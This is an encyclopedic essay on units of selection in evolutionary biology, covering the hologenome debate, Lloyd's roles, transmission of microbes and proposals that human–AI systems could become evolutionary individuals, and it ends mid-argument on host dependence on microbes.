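# Holobionts, hologenomes and human–AI systems as units of selection

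## Units of selection, holobionts and the claim about human–AI systems

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity on which natural selection acts. The textbook case is the single organism. A fast deer, for example, escapes its predators and has fast fawns. Biologists have also proposed genes, groups and whole species, and since 2008 some have argued for the holobiont, a host together with all the microbes living in or on it. Since 2023, some evolutionary biologists have argued that selection could also act on a human–AI composite (a person, team, firm or society together with the AI systems it uses) as a whole.

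Suppose a freight company hands its pricing and routing to an AI system. Within five years the company has taken most of its rivals' customers, and two of the rivals have closed. The unit of selection may have been the firm, if its managers would have succeeded with any decent software. It may have been the model, which the vendor now sells to many more companies because of the result. Or it may have been the firm together with its AI configuration, meaning the instructions, fine-tuning, stored memory and permissions that the firm has set or built up on top of the vendor's model. People could agree on every sales figure and still disagree about which it was. Biologists disagree about corals and cattle in much the same way, and part of their disagreement is over what "unit of selection" means.

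### Lewontin's three conditions

Most discussions start from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents correlate with their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. In a 1985 restatement, which the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, Lewontin described heredity more simply, saying that relatives resemble each other more than strangers do, and that offspring in particular resemble their parents.

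A hypothetical population of 100 aphids, half green and half red, shows how selection depends on heredity. For much of the year, these insects breed without mating, and each newborn has a single parent. Every green aphid leaves three surviving young and every red one leaves one. If the young match their parent's colour, the next generation has 150 green aphids and 50 red, and the green share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If a coin toss settles each newborn's colour instead, green parents still leave three times as many young, but about half of all the young are green, so the difference in fitness has no effect on the green share. If half the young inherit their colour and a coin toss settles the rest, the green share rises to 62.5 per cent. Much of the argument over holobionts is about how far young hosts inherit their parents' microbes rather than acquire them by chance.

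Lewontin deliberately made the conditions very general. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural as well as genetic inheritance. He also did not require competition for scarce resources. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. The entities do not have to be alive. He described test-tube experiments in which RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. When the experimenters added an inhibitor, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1. One can also replace "individual" in the list with "population" or "species", which makes it possible to ask the question about firms.

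Lewontin complained that biologists had accepted selection on units other than the individual with hardly any direct evidence. The evidence has since grown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised several times since), laboratory, field and breeding experiments have shown that selection among groups can be very effective.

Selection can also work on two levels at once, and in opposite directions. Lewontin's example is a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside a cell, the mutant's abnormal hereditary particles multiply at the expense of the normal ones, but a mould with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the abnormal type, while selection among moulds favours the normal one, so both particles and moulds are units of selection here.

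### Four meanings of one phrase

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks many disputes about units of selection arise because biologists have used the phrase for four different roles, and an entity can fill one role without filling the others.

An *interactor* is an entity that meets its environment as a whole, so that its success or failure affects what gets passed on. A deer is an interactor because a wolf catches the whole animal, not just its leg muscles. Lloyd took the notion from the philosopher David Hull. The most common statistical tool biologists now use to study interactors is contextual analysis, a form of regression that tests whether a trait of the group still predicts success after controlling for the traits of its members.

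The second role belongs to whatever carries the inheritance. A *replicator* passes on its structure directly by copying, as a gene does. Many philosophers now prefer the wider notion of a *reproducer*, an entity that has parents and offspring, with offspring resembling parents. They disagree about how wide this notion should be, and retroviruses were the test case. James Griesemer requires that some material pass from parent to offspring, while Peter Godfrey-Smith requires only that we can tell which entity came from which, and roughly where one ends and the next begins. The difference would matter a good deal for software, because copying a configuration from one machine to another transfers information but no material.

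The *beneficiary* is whatever gains from the process in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this could be lineages or species, but Richard Dawkins says it is the surviving genes. The *manifestor of adaptation* is the entity that ends up with the adaptations. For Lloyd, a change in a trait's frequency is not enough to count as an adaptation. Dark peppered moths became more common when industrial conditions favoured them, but they had existed all along and no new structure appeared. Darwin's finches evolved beak shapes beyond anything in the ancestral population. Both the moths and the finches were interactors, but only the finches show adaptation in the engineering sense. Lloyd says the most common error in reading the models is to find an interactor at some level and assume that adaptations must exist at that level too.

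A chicken and its DNA play different roles in selection. The chicken is an interactor because a fox eats or misses the whole bird. It is not a replicator, because it does not copy itself as a whole. The DNA in its egg is a replicator, with a potentially endless line of descendants, but the fox never interacts with that DNA directly. The chicken does qualify as a reproducer, a looser notion, because it has parents and chicks. Whether the chicken or its DNA is "the" unit of selection therefore depends on which role is meant.

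Suárez and Lloyd's *Units of Selection* uses three of Lloyd's roles, leaving out the beneficiary, and widens the hereditary role to include "reconstitutors", units that form anew in each generation without copying or material overlap. It counts vampire bats with their microbes as reconstitutors for the trait of living on blood. Godfrey-Smith rejects the division into roles. For him, "unit of selection" means only a member of a population that varies, reproduces and inherits, so an entity that does not reproduce is not a unit. On Lloyd's view, by contrast, a host with its microbes can be a unit of selection as an interactor even if the combination never reproduces as a whole.

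### How hosts get their microbes

A *symbiont* is an organism that lives in or on another, its host, whether it helps the host, harms it or does neither. Symbionts reach new hosts by *vertical transmission*, from parent to offspring, or by *horizontal transmission*, from the environment or unrelated hosts. *Transmission fidelity* is the probability that offspring carry the same symbiont as their parent because they inherited it. In nature it ranges from near zero to near one.

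Aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera* are near the top of that range. The aphids' diet lacks essential amino acids, which *Buchnera* makes inside their bodies. The bacterium has lost so many genes that it can no longer live anywhere else, and aphid mothers pass it on to their young. Stencel and Wloch-Salamon (2022), in *A pluralistic view of holobionts in the context of process ontology*, conclude that an aphid and its *Buchnera* together form a reproducer, but that a human and their gut microbes do not. Gut microbes do a large share of digestion, but people acquire most of them from their surroundings, so a child's microbes need not descend from its parents'.

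Many cases fall between vertical and horizontal transmission. In *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years*, Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg (2018) list termites, rabbits and koalas, which get gut microbes by eating droppings, a habit that mixes the two routes. They also list a squid that develops its light organ only in response to the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* and uses the light to avoid predators, but acquires the bacterium horizontally in every generation. The squid example shows that two organisms can need each other without being inherited together.

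### The words "holobiont" and "hologenome"

Biologists usually credit the term "holobiont" to Lynn Margulis, who used it in a 1991 volume edited with René Fester. But the idea is older, and Baedke, Fábregas-Tejeda and Nieves Delgado (2020) trace it to the German theoretical biologist Adolf Meyer-Abich, who introduced it in 1943 and whom later biologists almost entirely forgot. Margulis meant a host and the symbionts it cannot do without. In the 2000s, coral researchers extended the word to the whole microbial community. *What is the hologenome concept of evolution?* (Morris 2018) attributes this change to research on coral diseases, some of which seemed to come from a shift in the entire community rather than from an invading germ.

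The word "hologenome", meaning the combined genomes of a host and its microbes, appears in a 1997 paper by Jefferson and colleagues. The present dispute began in 2008, when Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg proposed that the holobiont with its hologenome is a level of selection in its own right. They also claimed that a significant fraction of the microbial genes passes to the next generation along with the host's. They accepted that this happens by many mechanisms and less precisely than for the host's own DNA.

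Used descriptively, "holobiont" means a host plus its microbes, and since every animal and plant has microbes, every animal and plant is one. The word is also used to make an evolutionary claim, that populations of holobionts vary in fitness and pass that variation on, so that selection acts on the combination. Douglas and Inkpen, in *The holobiont is not a useful model for most host-microbiome interactions*, report that when critics attacked the evolutionary claim, some defenders replied that the word had never implied it, since a holobiont may be a unit of selection but need not be. That seems fair as a point about definitions, but it also means that evidence that microbes matter to their hosts' health can't settle the evolutionary question by itself. Stencel and Wloch-Salamon keep the two senses apart. They call the human gut community part of a physiological individual but deny that most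 of its members are part of an evolutionary one.

### Transitions in individuality

Aphids and *Buchnera* have gone part of the way through a *transition in individuality*, an evolutionary change in which entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a new entity that reproduces as a whole. Genes completed such a transition when they came together in chromosomes, single cells when they formed animals and plants, and two kinds of microbe when they merged into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. The biologist David Queller divides these transitions into two kinds. In a *fraternal* transition the parts are relatives, like the cells of a body, and the difficulty is evolving a life cycle that lets the group reproduce as a group. In an *egalitarian* transition the parts are unrelated and bring different abilities, as in the origin of the complex cell. Conflict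 is harder to control in this kind, because each partner can gain by exploiting the other until their reproduction is tied together. Despite the name, the partners can end up in unequal roles. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that one partner in the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genome.

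### The claim about people and AI

The AI proposal borrows this last idea. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that as people and AI systems come to depend on each other, the two could become a single evolutionary individual, with selection acting on the collective. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, a news item on Rainey's work from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says that human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation, which are again Lewontin's conditions. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, supplements the evolutionary question with a separate one, whether the resulting individual would also have one mind.

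Biologists have made the claim about human–AI systems at several scales, and the evidence it would need differs with the scale. At the scale of a single person, Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines parents' AI devices passing their algorithms to the children's devices. That would be vertical transmission in a fairly literal sense, since the human in each human–AI pair already has parents and offspring.

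Firms lack that advantage. Rainey's 2026 paper concedes that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce, and suggests that they might begin to if a portable AI system carried one firm's routines into new firms. In Lloyd's terms, the freight company with its AI is already a plausible interactor, because customers respond to the price and delivery that the company and the AI produce together. It is not a reproducer, however, and growth alone will not make it one.

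Rainey's 2026 paper does not discuss teams, which fall between the person and the firm. Its reasoning can extend to them, since a team that works through a shared assistant might split, with each half taking a copy of the configuration. But teams dissolve and re-form so easily that it would often be hard to say which team descended from which.

The largest candidates are whole societies. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, a blog post summarising a paper of the same title, describes present competition between cultures giving way to faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI. Proposals to treat human groups as organisms do not depend on AI. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces a journal's theme issue, sets Rainey's idea beside two others, one in which an entire society gradually becomes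 a crude organism and one in which a closed group and its culture became such a unit more than half a million years ago. However, societies seldom have recognisable offspring. Some theorists of selection let differences in persistence stand in for differences in reproduction, and a claim that whole societies are units of selection probably needs that change to Lewontin's list.

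## The case that hosts and their microbes are selected together

When Zilber-Rosenberg and Rosenberg proposed the holobiont as a level of selection, they based the proposal on four principles. Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg restated them in their ten-year review:

1. All animals and plants carry abundant and diverse microbes, so all of them are holobionts.
2. A host and its microbes generally function as a distinct biological entity in their anatomy, metabolism, immunity, development and evolution.
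3. A significant fraction of the microbes' genes passes to the next generation together with the host's genes.
4. A hologenome can vary because the host's genome changes or because the microbes change, and the microbes can change faster.

If the four principles hold, holobionts meet Lewontin's conditions. But the review does not treat the principles as equally well supported, and several later defenders have looked for arguments that depend less on transmission.

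### The evidence for the four principles

Few people dispute that animals host many microbes. Surveys have found 87 bacterial species living with the worm *C. elegans*, 209 with fruit flies and about 5,700 in the human gut. Human gut bacteria carry some nine million different genes, roughly 400 times as many as the human genome. But having many microbes does not make a host and its microbes a unit of selection, and the more interesting evidence concerns what the microbes do.

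In some animals, host and microbes share the work of making a single chemical. Roughgarden, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Holobionts as Units of Selection and a Model of Their Population Dynamics*, describe a mealybug whose cells house a bacterium that has a second bacterium living inside it. To make the amino acid phenylalanine, the mealybug depends on three enzymes from the inner bacterium, five from the outer one and a last one from its own genome. Microbes can also help protect their host from infection. When researchers fed the harmful bacterium *Listeria* to mice raised without microbes, it reached numbers in the small intestine 10,000 times higher than in ordinary mice. Which microbes an animal has also matters, and Morris cites transplant experiments in which animals did worse with the microbes of another species. Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg consider the principle about function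 largely substantiated, but they grant that the microbes' contribution to survival varies enormously from one host to another.

Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg's best illustration of rapid variation comes from fruit flies. In 1989 the biologist Dodd raised part of a population on molasses and the rest on starch, and found that the flies came to prefer mates raised on the same food. The preference appeared too quickly for the accepted theory to explain. Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg suspected that the flies' bacteria caused it. Antibiotics removed the preference, and infecting the treated flies with a single species of bacterium from starch-fed flies restored it. A human gut bacterium common in Japan has acquired genes from a marine bacterium that lives on raw seaweed, and these genes let its hosts digest a seaweed carbohydrate that Westerners cannot. Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg argue that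 such quick changes could keep a holobiont alive in new conditions until the host genome, which evolves more slowly, adapts.

They call the principle about transmission "the most contentious". Some of the evidence for it is direct. Researchers have found identical bacterial strains in mothers' milk and in their infants, and human milk contains sugars that infants cannot digest but that feed one group of these bacteria. Moeller and colleagues traced strains from two common families of gut bacteria in humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, and found that the strains had stayed within each host lineage for hundreds of thousands of generations. But researchers found in another analysis that apes acquire most of their microbes horizontally and inherit only some. The review concludes that vertical transmission has maintained microbes for thousands of generations in some animals, but that one cannot generalise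 from these cases.

Even the finding about ape strains is weaker support than it looks. Selection among the holobionts of one population requires young to resemble their own parents more than they resemble their neighbours, and a comparison between species can't show that. Bacteria could pass freely among all the chimpanzees in a forest without ever reaching a human. Chimpanzees and humans would then have different strains, even though a young chimpanzee might have caught its strains from a neighbour.

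### Treating a microbe as a gene

Bordenstein and Theis (2015), in *Host Biology in Light of the Microbiome*, propose following microbes through a host population with the tools evolutionary theory already uses for genes. Geneticists measure what share of individuals carry a gene variant and how that share changes over the generations, and the same can be done for a bacterium. If 10 per cent of the insects in a field carry it this year and 30 per cent of their descendants do later, the calculation is the same as for a gene. Acquiring a microbe then counts as a mutation, though a large one that brings in hundreds of genes at once, and losing it counts as a deletion. When a resident microbe multiplies, the effect resembles a gene duplication, because the holobiont has more copies of the same genes.

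*Holobionts and their hologenomes* (Haag 2018) describes an experiment on stinkbugs that shows how well the comparison between microbes and genes can work. Mothers in one group of stinkbugs leave capsules of bacteria beside their eggs, and the newly hatched young feed from the capsules. One species is a pest of legume crops, but few of a close relative's eggs hatch on the same plants. When experimenters swapped the two species' bacteria, the pest's hatching rate fell and its relative's became normal. A breeder who didn't know about the bacteria would probably have concluded that the pest had a gene for living on crops.

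An obvious objection is that a host's microbes may not pass to its offspring along with its genes. Bordenstein and Theis reply that sexual reproduction also breaks up combinations of genes. They use a quantity, Θ, for the degree to which offspring inherit a combination intact, whether of genes or of a host and a microbe. Selection has little effect on the combination when Θ is low, but as Θ gets high the combination evolves much as a single gene would. They expect most natural cases to fall in between.

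The parallel is imperfect. Sexual reproduction breaks up gene combinations gradually, and even two genes on different chromosomes keep half of any association between them from one generation to the next. If young hosts take their microbes at random from a common pool, the association between host and microbes disappears in one generation. Haag defends the comparison by pointing to the makeup of ordinary genomes. In many species, including humans, more than half of the genome derives from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome and occasionally cross into other species. Biologists still consider such organisms individuals, so having parts that multiply on their own cannot by itself disqualify a holobiont from being one.

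The proposal is testable. Bordenstein and Theis predict that young animals' microbes will resemble those their parents had at the same age more than those of unrelated adults. They also predict that microbes labelled experimentally in the parents will appear more often in the offspring than in the offspring's peers, and that hosts will have evolved ways of passing on helpful microbes. To make the proposal testable, defenders have to assess each microbe separately instead of the whole community at once. Each microbe has its own Θ, and a host may form a lasting combination with only three of its thousand or so microbial species.

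Some supporters think that comparing even a single microbial species to a gene goes too far. Lloyd and Wade (2019), in *Criteria for Holobionts from Community Genetics*, object that a microbe has a whole genome, and that some of its genes may evolve in step with the host's while others respond to quite different pressures.

### Holobionts as interactors

Lloyd's own defence relies on the interactor role, which many hosts fill together with their microbes. A cow cannot digest grass without the microbes in its rumen, so how well it copes with poor pasture depends on both. Glowing bacteria help a squid escape predators' notice, and the squid's survival affects how many descendants both partners leave. This is true whether or not the squid got its bacteria from its mother.

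Lloyd, with Roughgarden and colleagues, claims that holobionts are reproducers and manifestors of adaptation as well as interactors. The group also provides a mathematical model of holobiont populations. Their claim about reproduction depends partly on counting any direct passage of microbes from parent to offspring as vertical transmission, including when a baby picks up microbes in the birth canal. But the claims are separable, so a reader who doubts that human families hand down their gut communities can still accept that a human and their gut microbes face an infection together.

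This separation lets Lloyd rest the case on function, for which the evidence is good, and leave transmission to be settled host by host. Wherever transmission fails, she gives up cumulative evolution of the combination. Suppose a storm kills the squid with dim lights. The survivors' young start again with bacteria from the water, so the successful pairings are not passed on. Any lasting improvement has to build up in the squid's genes or in the bacteria's. The interactor role also leaves open how many other partners would qualify.

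In *Getting the Hologenome Concept Right*, Theis, Dheilly and colleagues (2016) deny that they ever meant the holobiont is the main unit of selection, as critics have often taken the hologenome idea to mean. The fifteen researchers who signed this reply, including Lloyd, Bordenstein, Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg, say that the holobiont is one unit among several, and that which unit matters most depends on the trait. Large parts of a hologenome may drift without selection, or contain partners in conflict. They also admit some inconsistency, since a few of them had earlier written that cooperation with microbes was the primary driver of animal and plant evolution. The more modest claim is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that a given trait of a coral or a cow evolved because holobionts competed, which has to be shown for each trait. Supporters have continued to organise, and in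 2024 Bordenstein and the Holobiont Biology Network published a statement in *Science* on holobiont biology as a discipline.

### Fitness that belongs to a pair

Lloyd and Wade try to specify when selection can act on the holobiont. They draw on community genetics, the study of how genes in one species affect the fitness of another. Their central concept is *epistasis* between species, where the effect of a host gene depends on its microbe's genes, and vice versa.

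The argument begins with a host that has no microbial partner. A plant variant H raises its bearer's fitness by an amount *s*, but only on salty soil. If salty soil covers a fraction *f* of the habitat and seeds land at random, H has an average advantage of *s* × *f*. This advantage stays the same however common H becomes, because the spread of H doesn't make more of the soil salty.

Now replace the soil with a microbe. Every host carries one microbe, and hosts and microbes pair up at random in each generation. H helps its bearer only if the microbe is of variant M, and M gains an advantage *t* only when it lives in an H host. Write *h* for the share of hosts with H and *m* for the share of microbes with M. The changes in one generation are then:

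Δ*h* = *s* × *m* × *h*(1 − *h*) / (1 + *s* × *m* × *h*)

Δ*m* = *t* × *h* × *m*(1 − *m*) / (1 + *t* × *h* × *m*)

Here *m* replaces *f*, the fraction of salty soil, and unlike *f* it can evolve. The more common either H or M becomes, the larger the other's advantage. Suppose *s* and *t* are both 10 per cent and each variant starts at a share of 10 per cent. H then begins with an average advantage of 1 per cent, the same as if a tenth of the soil were salty. In the soil case, H would take about 220 generations to reach half the population. With the microbe, it takes a little over 100, and by then its advantage has grown to 5 per cent.

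This answers a common criticism, that a host adapts to reliable microbes just as it adapts to the weather. Lloyd and Wade argue that this is true only where the microbes do not evolve in response. They think the squid may be such a case, because only a tiny fraction of *Vibrio fischeri* lives in squid at any time and the rest live in other conditions. They call such a one-sided association a *demibiont*, and they coin *euholobiont* for a community whose members have adapted to one another genetically and cannot live apart.

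The same equations describe conflict if one changes a sign. If M profits from H hosts while harming them, *t* is positive and *s* is negative. H becomes rarer, so M finds fewer of the hosts it thrives on and its advantage shrinks. Selection therefore slows down under conflict, whereas it speeds up under mutual benefit. Lloyd and Wade think this may explain why bacteria that have become helpful partners rarely go back to being parasites. They acknowledge that no runaway process follows if selection instead depends on the difference between the partners' traits, as it might with predators and prey. The equations also leave out a third variant of microbe that takes the benefit and gives nothing back, so they cannot show that such a cheat would fail. Lloyd and Wade base that claim on other models and on field studies that looked for cheats and found little evidence of them.

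Selection can make the pairing of hosts and microbes non-random. When partners pair at random, as they have so far, one could still say that each species evolves separately in the presence of the other. Suppose half the hosts carry H and half the microbes are M, so that with random pairing a quarter of all holobionts have both, and these leave 20 per cent more offspring than the rest. After selection, H and M have each risen to 52.4 per cent. With random pairing at these frequencies, 27.4 per cent of holobionts would have both, but the actual figure is 28.6 per cent. This small excess exists only because selection favoured the combination.

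If all young hosts draw their microbes from a common pool, the excess disappears, although H and M both stay more common than before selection. If a fraction *v* of the young inherit their parent's microbe, that fraction of the excess survives, and the next round of selection can add to it.

Lloyd and Wade derive two criteria from this. The holobiont is an interactor if some part of fitness cannot be credited to either partner alone. It is also a reproducer if *v* is greater than zero. They add that inheritance need not come first. Models by Drown and colleagues indicate that when a combination is beneficial, genes that increase vertical transmission spread along with it, so selection on loosely associated pairs can tighten the association over time.

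This is probably the most rigorous of the defences, since it turns a dispute about words into two measurable quantities. It also does not assume that selection on hosts and on microbes must stop before selection on holobionts can begin. But requiring only some inheritance, however little, is a very weak requirement. If *v* is 1 per cent, 99 per cent of the excess is lost in every generation, and selection on combinations has almost no effect. Bordenstein and Theis make a similar point about a low Θ. Lloyd and Wade themselves accept that a holobiont can meet both criteria without selection at its level being the strongest force. It therefore seems more useful to ask how large the two quantities are than whether they exceed zero, and for most hosts nobody knows. Lloyd and Wade report that almost no one has studied how common such fitness effects are, and that the few existing studies looked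 within single species.

### Inheriting the means of acquiring microbes

A child might have microbes similar to its parents' without getting them from its parents. Devanesan (2025), in *Are Physiological Individuals Evolutionary Individuals?*, uses this possibility to defend the view that hosts and their microbes are selected together, with the immune system as the link.

The argument combines two existing theories. The philosopher Ellen Clarke holds that selection can act on an object if it has *policing* mechanisms, which limit selection among its parts, and *demarcating* mechanisms, which keep it distinct from other objects of its kind. The immune system serves as both, since it destroys mutant cells and controls what enters the body. The philosopher Thomas Pradeu holds that whatever an organism's immune system encounters and tolerates is part of that organism, which makes gut bacteria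 parts of a human being. Pradeu denies that this makes every holobiont an evolutionary individual, but Devanesan thinks it does when combined with Clarke's theory.

Hosts and their microbes must also meet Lewontin's conditions to be selected together. Variation is easy to find, since even identical twins carry different communities of microbes. On heredity, Devanesan points out that children inherit many of the receptors their immune systems use to recognise microbes. They may also inherit some adjustments their parents' immune systems made during life, through chemical changes that affect how genes work. A child who inherits these immune traits will tend to admit microbes similar to its parents', in similar proportions, wherever the microbes come from.

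Godfrey-Smith had used the squid to argue the opposite. The bacteria in a young squid may descend from bacteria in many other squid, or from bacteria that have not lived in a squid for generations, so he sees separate lines of squid and bacteria but no lines of squid-with-bacteria. Devanesan replies that Lewontin never required offspring to get all their parts from their parents, or to have any particular number of parents. On Devanesan's reading, parents need only help to cause the offspring, which must resemble them more than chance would predict. Devanesan accepts the odd consequences of this view. If a doctor passes a bacterium to a baby while delivering it, as in an example from Derek Skillings, the doctor may count as a third parent of the baby holobiont.

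The defence covers microbes that hosts acquire from their surroundings, which are a large share of all microbes, but it relies on a very loose notion of parenthood. It also has trouble separating recurrence from heredity. Every healthy squid houses *Vibrio fischeri*, so a squid resembles its mother in this respect no more than it resembles any other squid, whereas selection needs differences that run in families. Where families admit different microbes because of inherited immune genes, one could say that the host has passed on a trait of its own, without referring to the holobiont. Most of the work on inherited immune adjustments concerns infections, and evidence that these adjustments affect tolerance of helpful microbes is only beginning to appear. Devanesan claims only that holobionts are evolutionary individuals to a minimal but significant degree.

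### Patterns that recur and things that last

Two people's guts can contain quite different species and still do the same chemical work, because many species carry genes for the same task. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle and the philosopher Austin Booth took this as a reason to look for the unit of selection in the pattern of interaction among hosts and microbes, rather than in their lineages. Their slogan, which Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg cite with approval, is "It's the song, not the singer", where the song is the pattern of interaction and the singers are the lineages.

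In a simple pattern of interaction, one kind of bacterium breaks down plant fibre and a second lives on what the first releases, producing an acid that feeds the host. If a course of antibiotics kills the second kind, the waste from the first goes uneaten. Another species that can use the waste soon moves in and the acid returns, so the pattern continues with a different species. Doolittle and Booth argue that such patterns vary, that later instances resemble earlier ones, and that some patterns spread and last better than others. If so, selection can act on them. Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen developed the idea further in 2018.

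Work with simulated communities also suggests a mechanism for this. *Persistence of functional microbiota composition across generations* proposes that a few vertically inherited microbes start a succession, much as the first plants on bare ground prepare it for later ones, and that the succession rebuilds the community's functions in each new host. A host would then need to inherit only the founders, though the process is robust only if other microbes arrive from outside. It is not yet known whether this mechanism holds for a wide range of animals.

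The idea fits the cases that are hardest for the other defences, in which species come and go while their functions continue. But its supporters have to stretch the word "reproduction" to cover the reappearance of a pattern, and they no longer claim that a particular cow with its particular microbes is the unit of selection. They also need to show that earlier instances of the pattern help to bring about later ones. Any warm gut full of fibre may end up with fibre-digesting bacteria simply because they can feed there, and a pattern that would have appeared anyway has not been inherited.

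Philosophers such as Frédéric Bouchard and Pierrick Bourrat go further, arguing that selection doesn't require reproduction and can consist in some things lasting longer than others. For example, half of 100 old coral colonies might house heat-tolerant algae during a stretch of hot years in which no colony reproduces. If 80 per cent of the heat-tolerant colonies survive and 40 per cent of the others do, 40 of the first kind and 20 of the second will remain. The heat-tolerant share will have risen from a half to two thirds, even though there were no offspring to inherit the algae.

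This suits long-lived holobionts and those whose parents and offspring are hard to tell apart. But survival alone only removes some of what already exists and, like the spread of dark peppered moths, produces no new structure. Things that persist can improve if they change during their lives, as a coral might by taking in hardier algae, and those that last longest have the most time to do so. However, each colony has to find its own improvements, whereas a reproducing population can start its next round of changes from many copies of its best member.

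## The case that hosts and their microbes are selected separately

The main critics of the hologenome concept accept that selection sometimes acts on a host and its microbes together. Moran and Sloan (2015), in *The Hologenome Concept*, count aphids and *Buchnera* as a clear case because both have features that make sense only as adaptations serving the pair. They think selection may also have acted on a squid together with its glowing bacteria. They object to assuming joint selection in other hosts before anyone has shown it.

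### Where the burden of proof lies

Moran and Sloan think hosts and microbes often affect each other's evolution. Calling the holobiont the primary unit of selection is a much larger claim. For it to be true, microbes would have to evolve mainly in ways that help the whole holobiont reproduce, and something would have to limit the conflicts between host and microbe.

One proposal is to start from the null hypothesis that neither the host nor its microbes have any trait that evolved through selection on the hologenome, and to keep that assumption until the evidence rules it out. Suppose a beetle's gut bacterium makes a vitamin the beetle needs. Under the null hypothesis, the bacterium makes the vitamin for its own growth and some of it leaks out. A researcher could reject this by showing that the bacterium makes far more than it can use, to its own detriment, and that the strains that overproduce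 it spread because their hosts leave more young.

It is reasonable to start by assuming that hosts and their microbes are selected separately, because each reproduces and so undergoes selection anyway, whereas selection on the combination requires further conditions. In *Holes in the Hologenome*, Douglas and Werren (2016) accept that selection can act on a host and its microbes as a unit, but they consider the evidence weak and the necessary conditions unlikely. The partners would have to stay together across generations, which a host and one of its microbes may do, but the whole community is unlikely to.

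Lloyd and Wade noted that hardly anyone has measured joint fitness effects, so for most hosts, whichever side has the burden of proof will lose. The null hypothesis may remain unrejected for a cow or a coral only because nobody has tested it. Morris adds that tight partnerships like the aphid's must have developed from looser ones, so selection on the holobiont may already be acting weakly in some partnerships that look loose today. The critics' rule seems right for a claim about one trait of one host, but it helps much less in estimating how often selection acts on holobionts.

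### Similar microbes in related hosts

Closely related hosts tend to have similar microbes, a pattern called *phylosymbiosis*. In *Phylosymbiosis*, Brooks, Kohl and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern under controlled conditions in 24 species of deer mice, fruit flies, mosquitoes and parasitic wasps. They also re-examined data on seven kinds of wild hominid (great apes and humans), and found evidence of the pattern in all five groups.

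Moran and Sloan point out that phylosymbiosis, the pattern in which more closely related hosts have more similar microbes, can arise even if the microbes have not descended alongside their hosts. Suppose two sister species of mouse have inherited an acidic gut from their common ancestor, while a more distant cousin has a milder one. All three pick up bacteria from the same soil. Acid-tolerant bacteria settle in the sister species and other kinds settle in the cousin, so the sisters have more similar microbes. None of the bacteria have evolved in response to the mice, and they may have reached the area only last year. In computer simulations, a filter this simple has been enough to produce phylosymbiosis.

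Laboratory conditions can rule out a shared habitat or diet as the reason related hosts have similar microbes, but not the possibility that the host's body filters which microbes can live in it. The finding that animals do worse with microbes from another host species isn't decisive either, because a host that had adapted to its usual microbes would do worse with unfamiliar ones even if its usual microbes had never adapted to it.

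Family trees are better evidence. In *codiversification*, the microbes' family tree branches where their hosts' does, as it does for *Buchnera* and aphids. Matching trees show some kind of shared history, but they do not show *coevolution*, in which each partner changes in response to selection by the other. A new mountain range can split a species of mouse and a species of beetle at the same time, and their trees will then match even if the two never interact. One partner may also follow the other without affecting it. The stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* has diversified in parallel with human populations, but it is not evident that humans have changed in response. The same caution applies to the gut strains that have stayed within separate ape lineages.

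Biologists have met this demanding standard for plants and insects. They once disagreed about whether plant toxins had evolved as defences or were by-products of the plant's chemistry to which insects had adapted. Some of the evidence that settled the matter came from butterflies and their food plants, where defences and counter-defences had evolved in sequence. More came from plant populations whose toxin levels had recently changed with the number of herbivores they faced. Even so, proving that hosts and microbes coevolved would not prove that they are selected as a unit, because most documented coevolution between species is hostile, as between hosts and the germs that infect them.

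### Close association without coevolution

Moran and Sloan argue that an animal's gut can be as selective a habitat as a showerhead, without any shared history between the animal and its bacteria. Showerheads house characteristic communities, a small subset of the microbes that live in water, because they are a distinctive place to live, and nobody thinks that showerheads and microbes have adapted to each other.

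An association can also be very intimate without involving coevolution. Some sea slugs eat algae and keep the algae's chloroplasts, the parts that carry out photosynthesis, working inside their own bodies for up to several months. The eaten algae leave no descendants by this route, so their chloroplasts can't have evolved to serve the slugs. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* colonises the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis in a characteristic way and greatly affects their health. But it lives mainly in soil, and human lungs are probably too small a part of its habitat to have shaped its evolution.

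Some defenders of the holobiont would answer that partners such as the mealybug and its two bacteria share their chemistry too closely to be separate individuals. *Multispecies individuals*, a philosophical paper on this kind of argument, compares two groups of species that divide up the same life-sustaining chemistry. It argues that defenders of the holobiont would call one group an individual and the other separate organisms that depend on each other. If so, shared chemistry cannot be what makes a group an individual.

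### Dependence on a microbe that never evolved to help

Much of the evidence for holobionts comes from showing that removing the microbes harms the host. But critics argue that a host can come to need a microbe that has never benefited it.

Suppose an animal's gut matures when the animal's own genes give the signal. A bacterium lives in the gut for the warmth and food. At first, the animal raises six young with or without the bacterium. Because the bacterium is always there, one of its waste products is as reliable a signal as the animal's own. A mutation then makes the gut respond to the waste product instead. Carriers of the mutation still raise six young, so it can spread by chance, and it will spread faster if giving up the old signal saves energy. Further mutations may then disable the old signal, since nothing depends on it any more.

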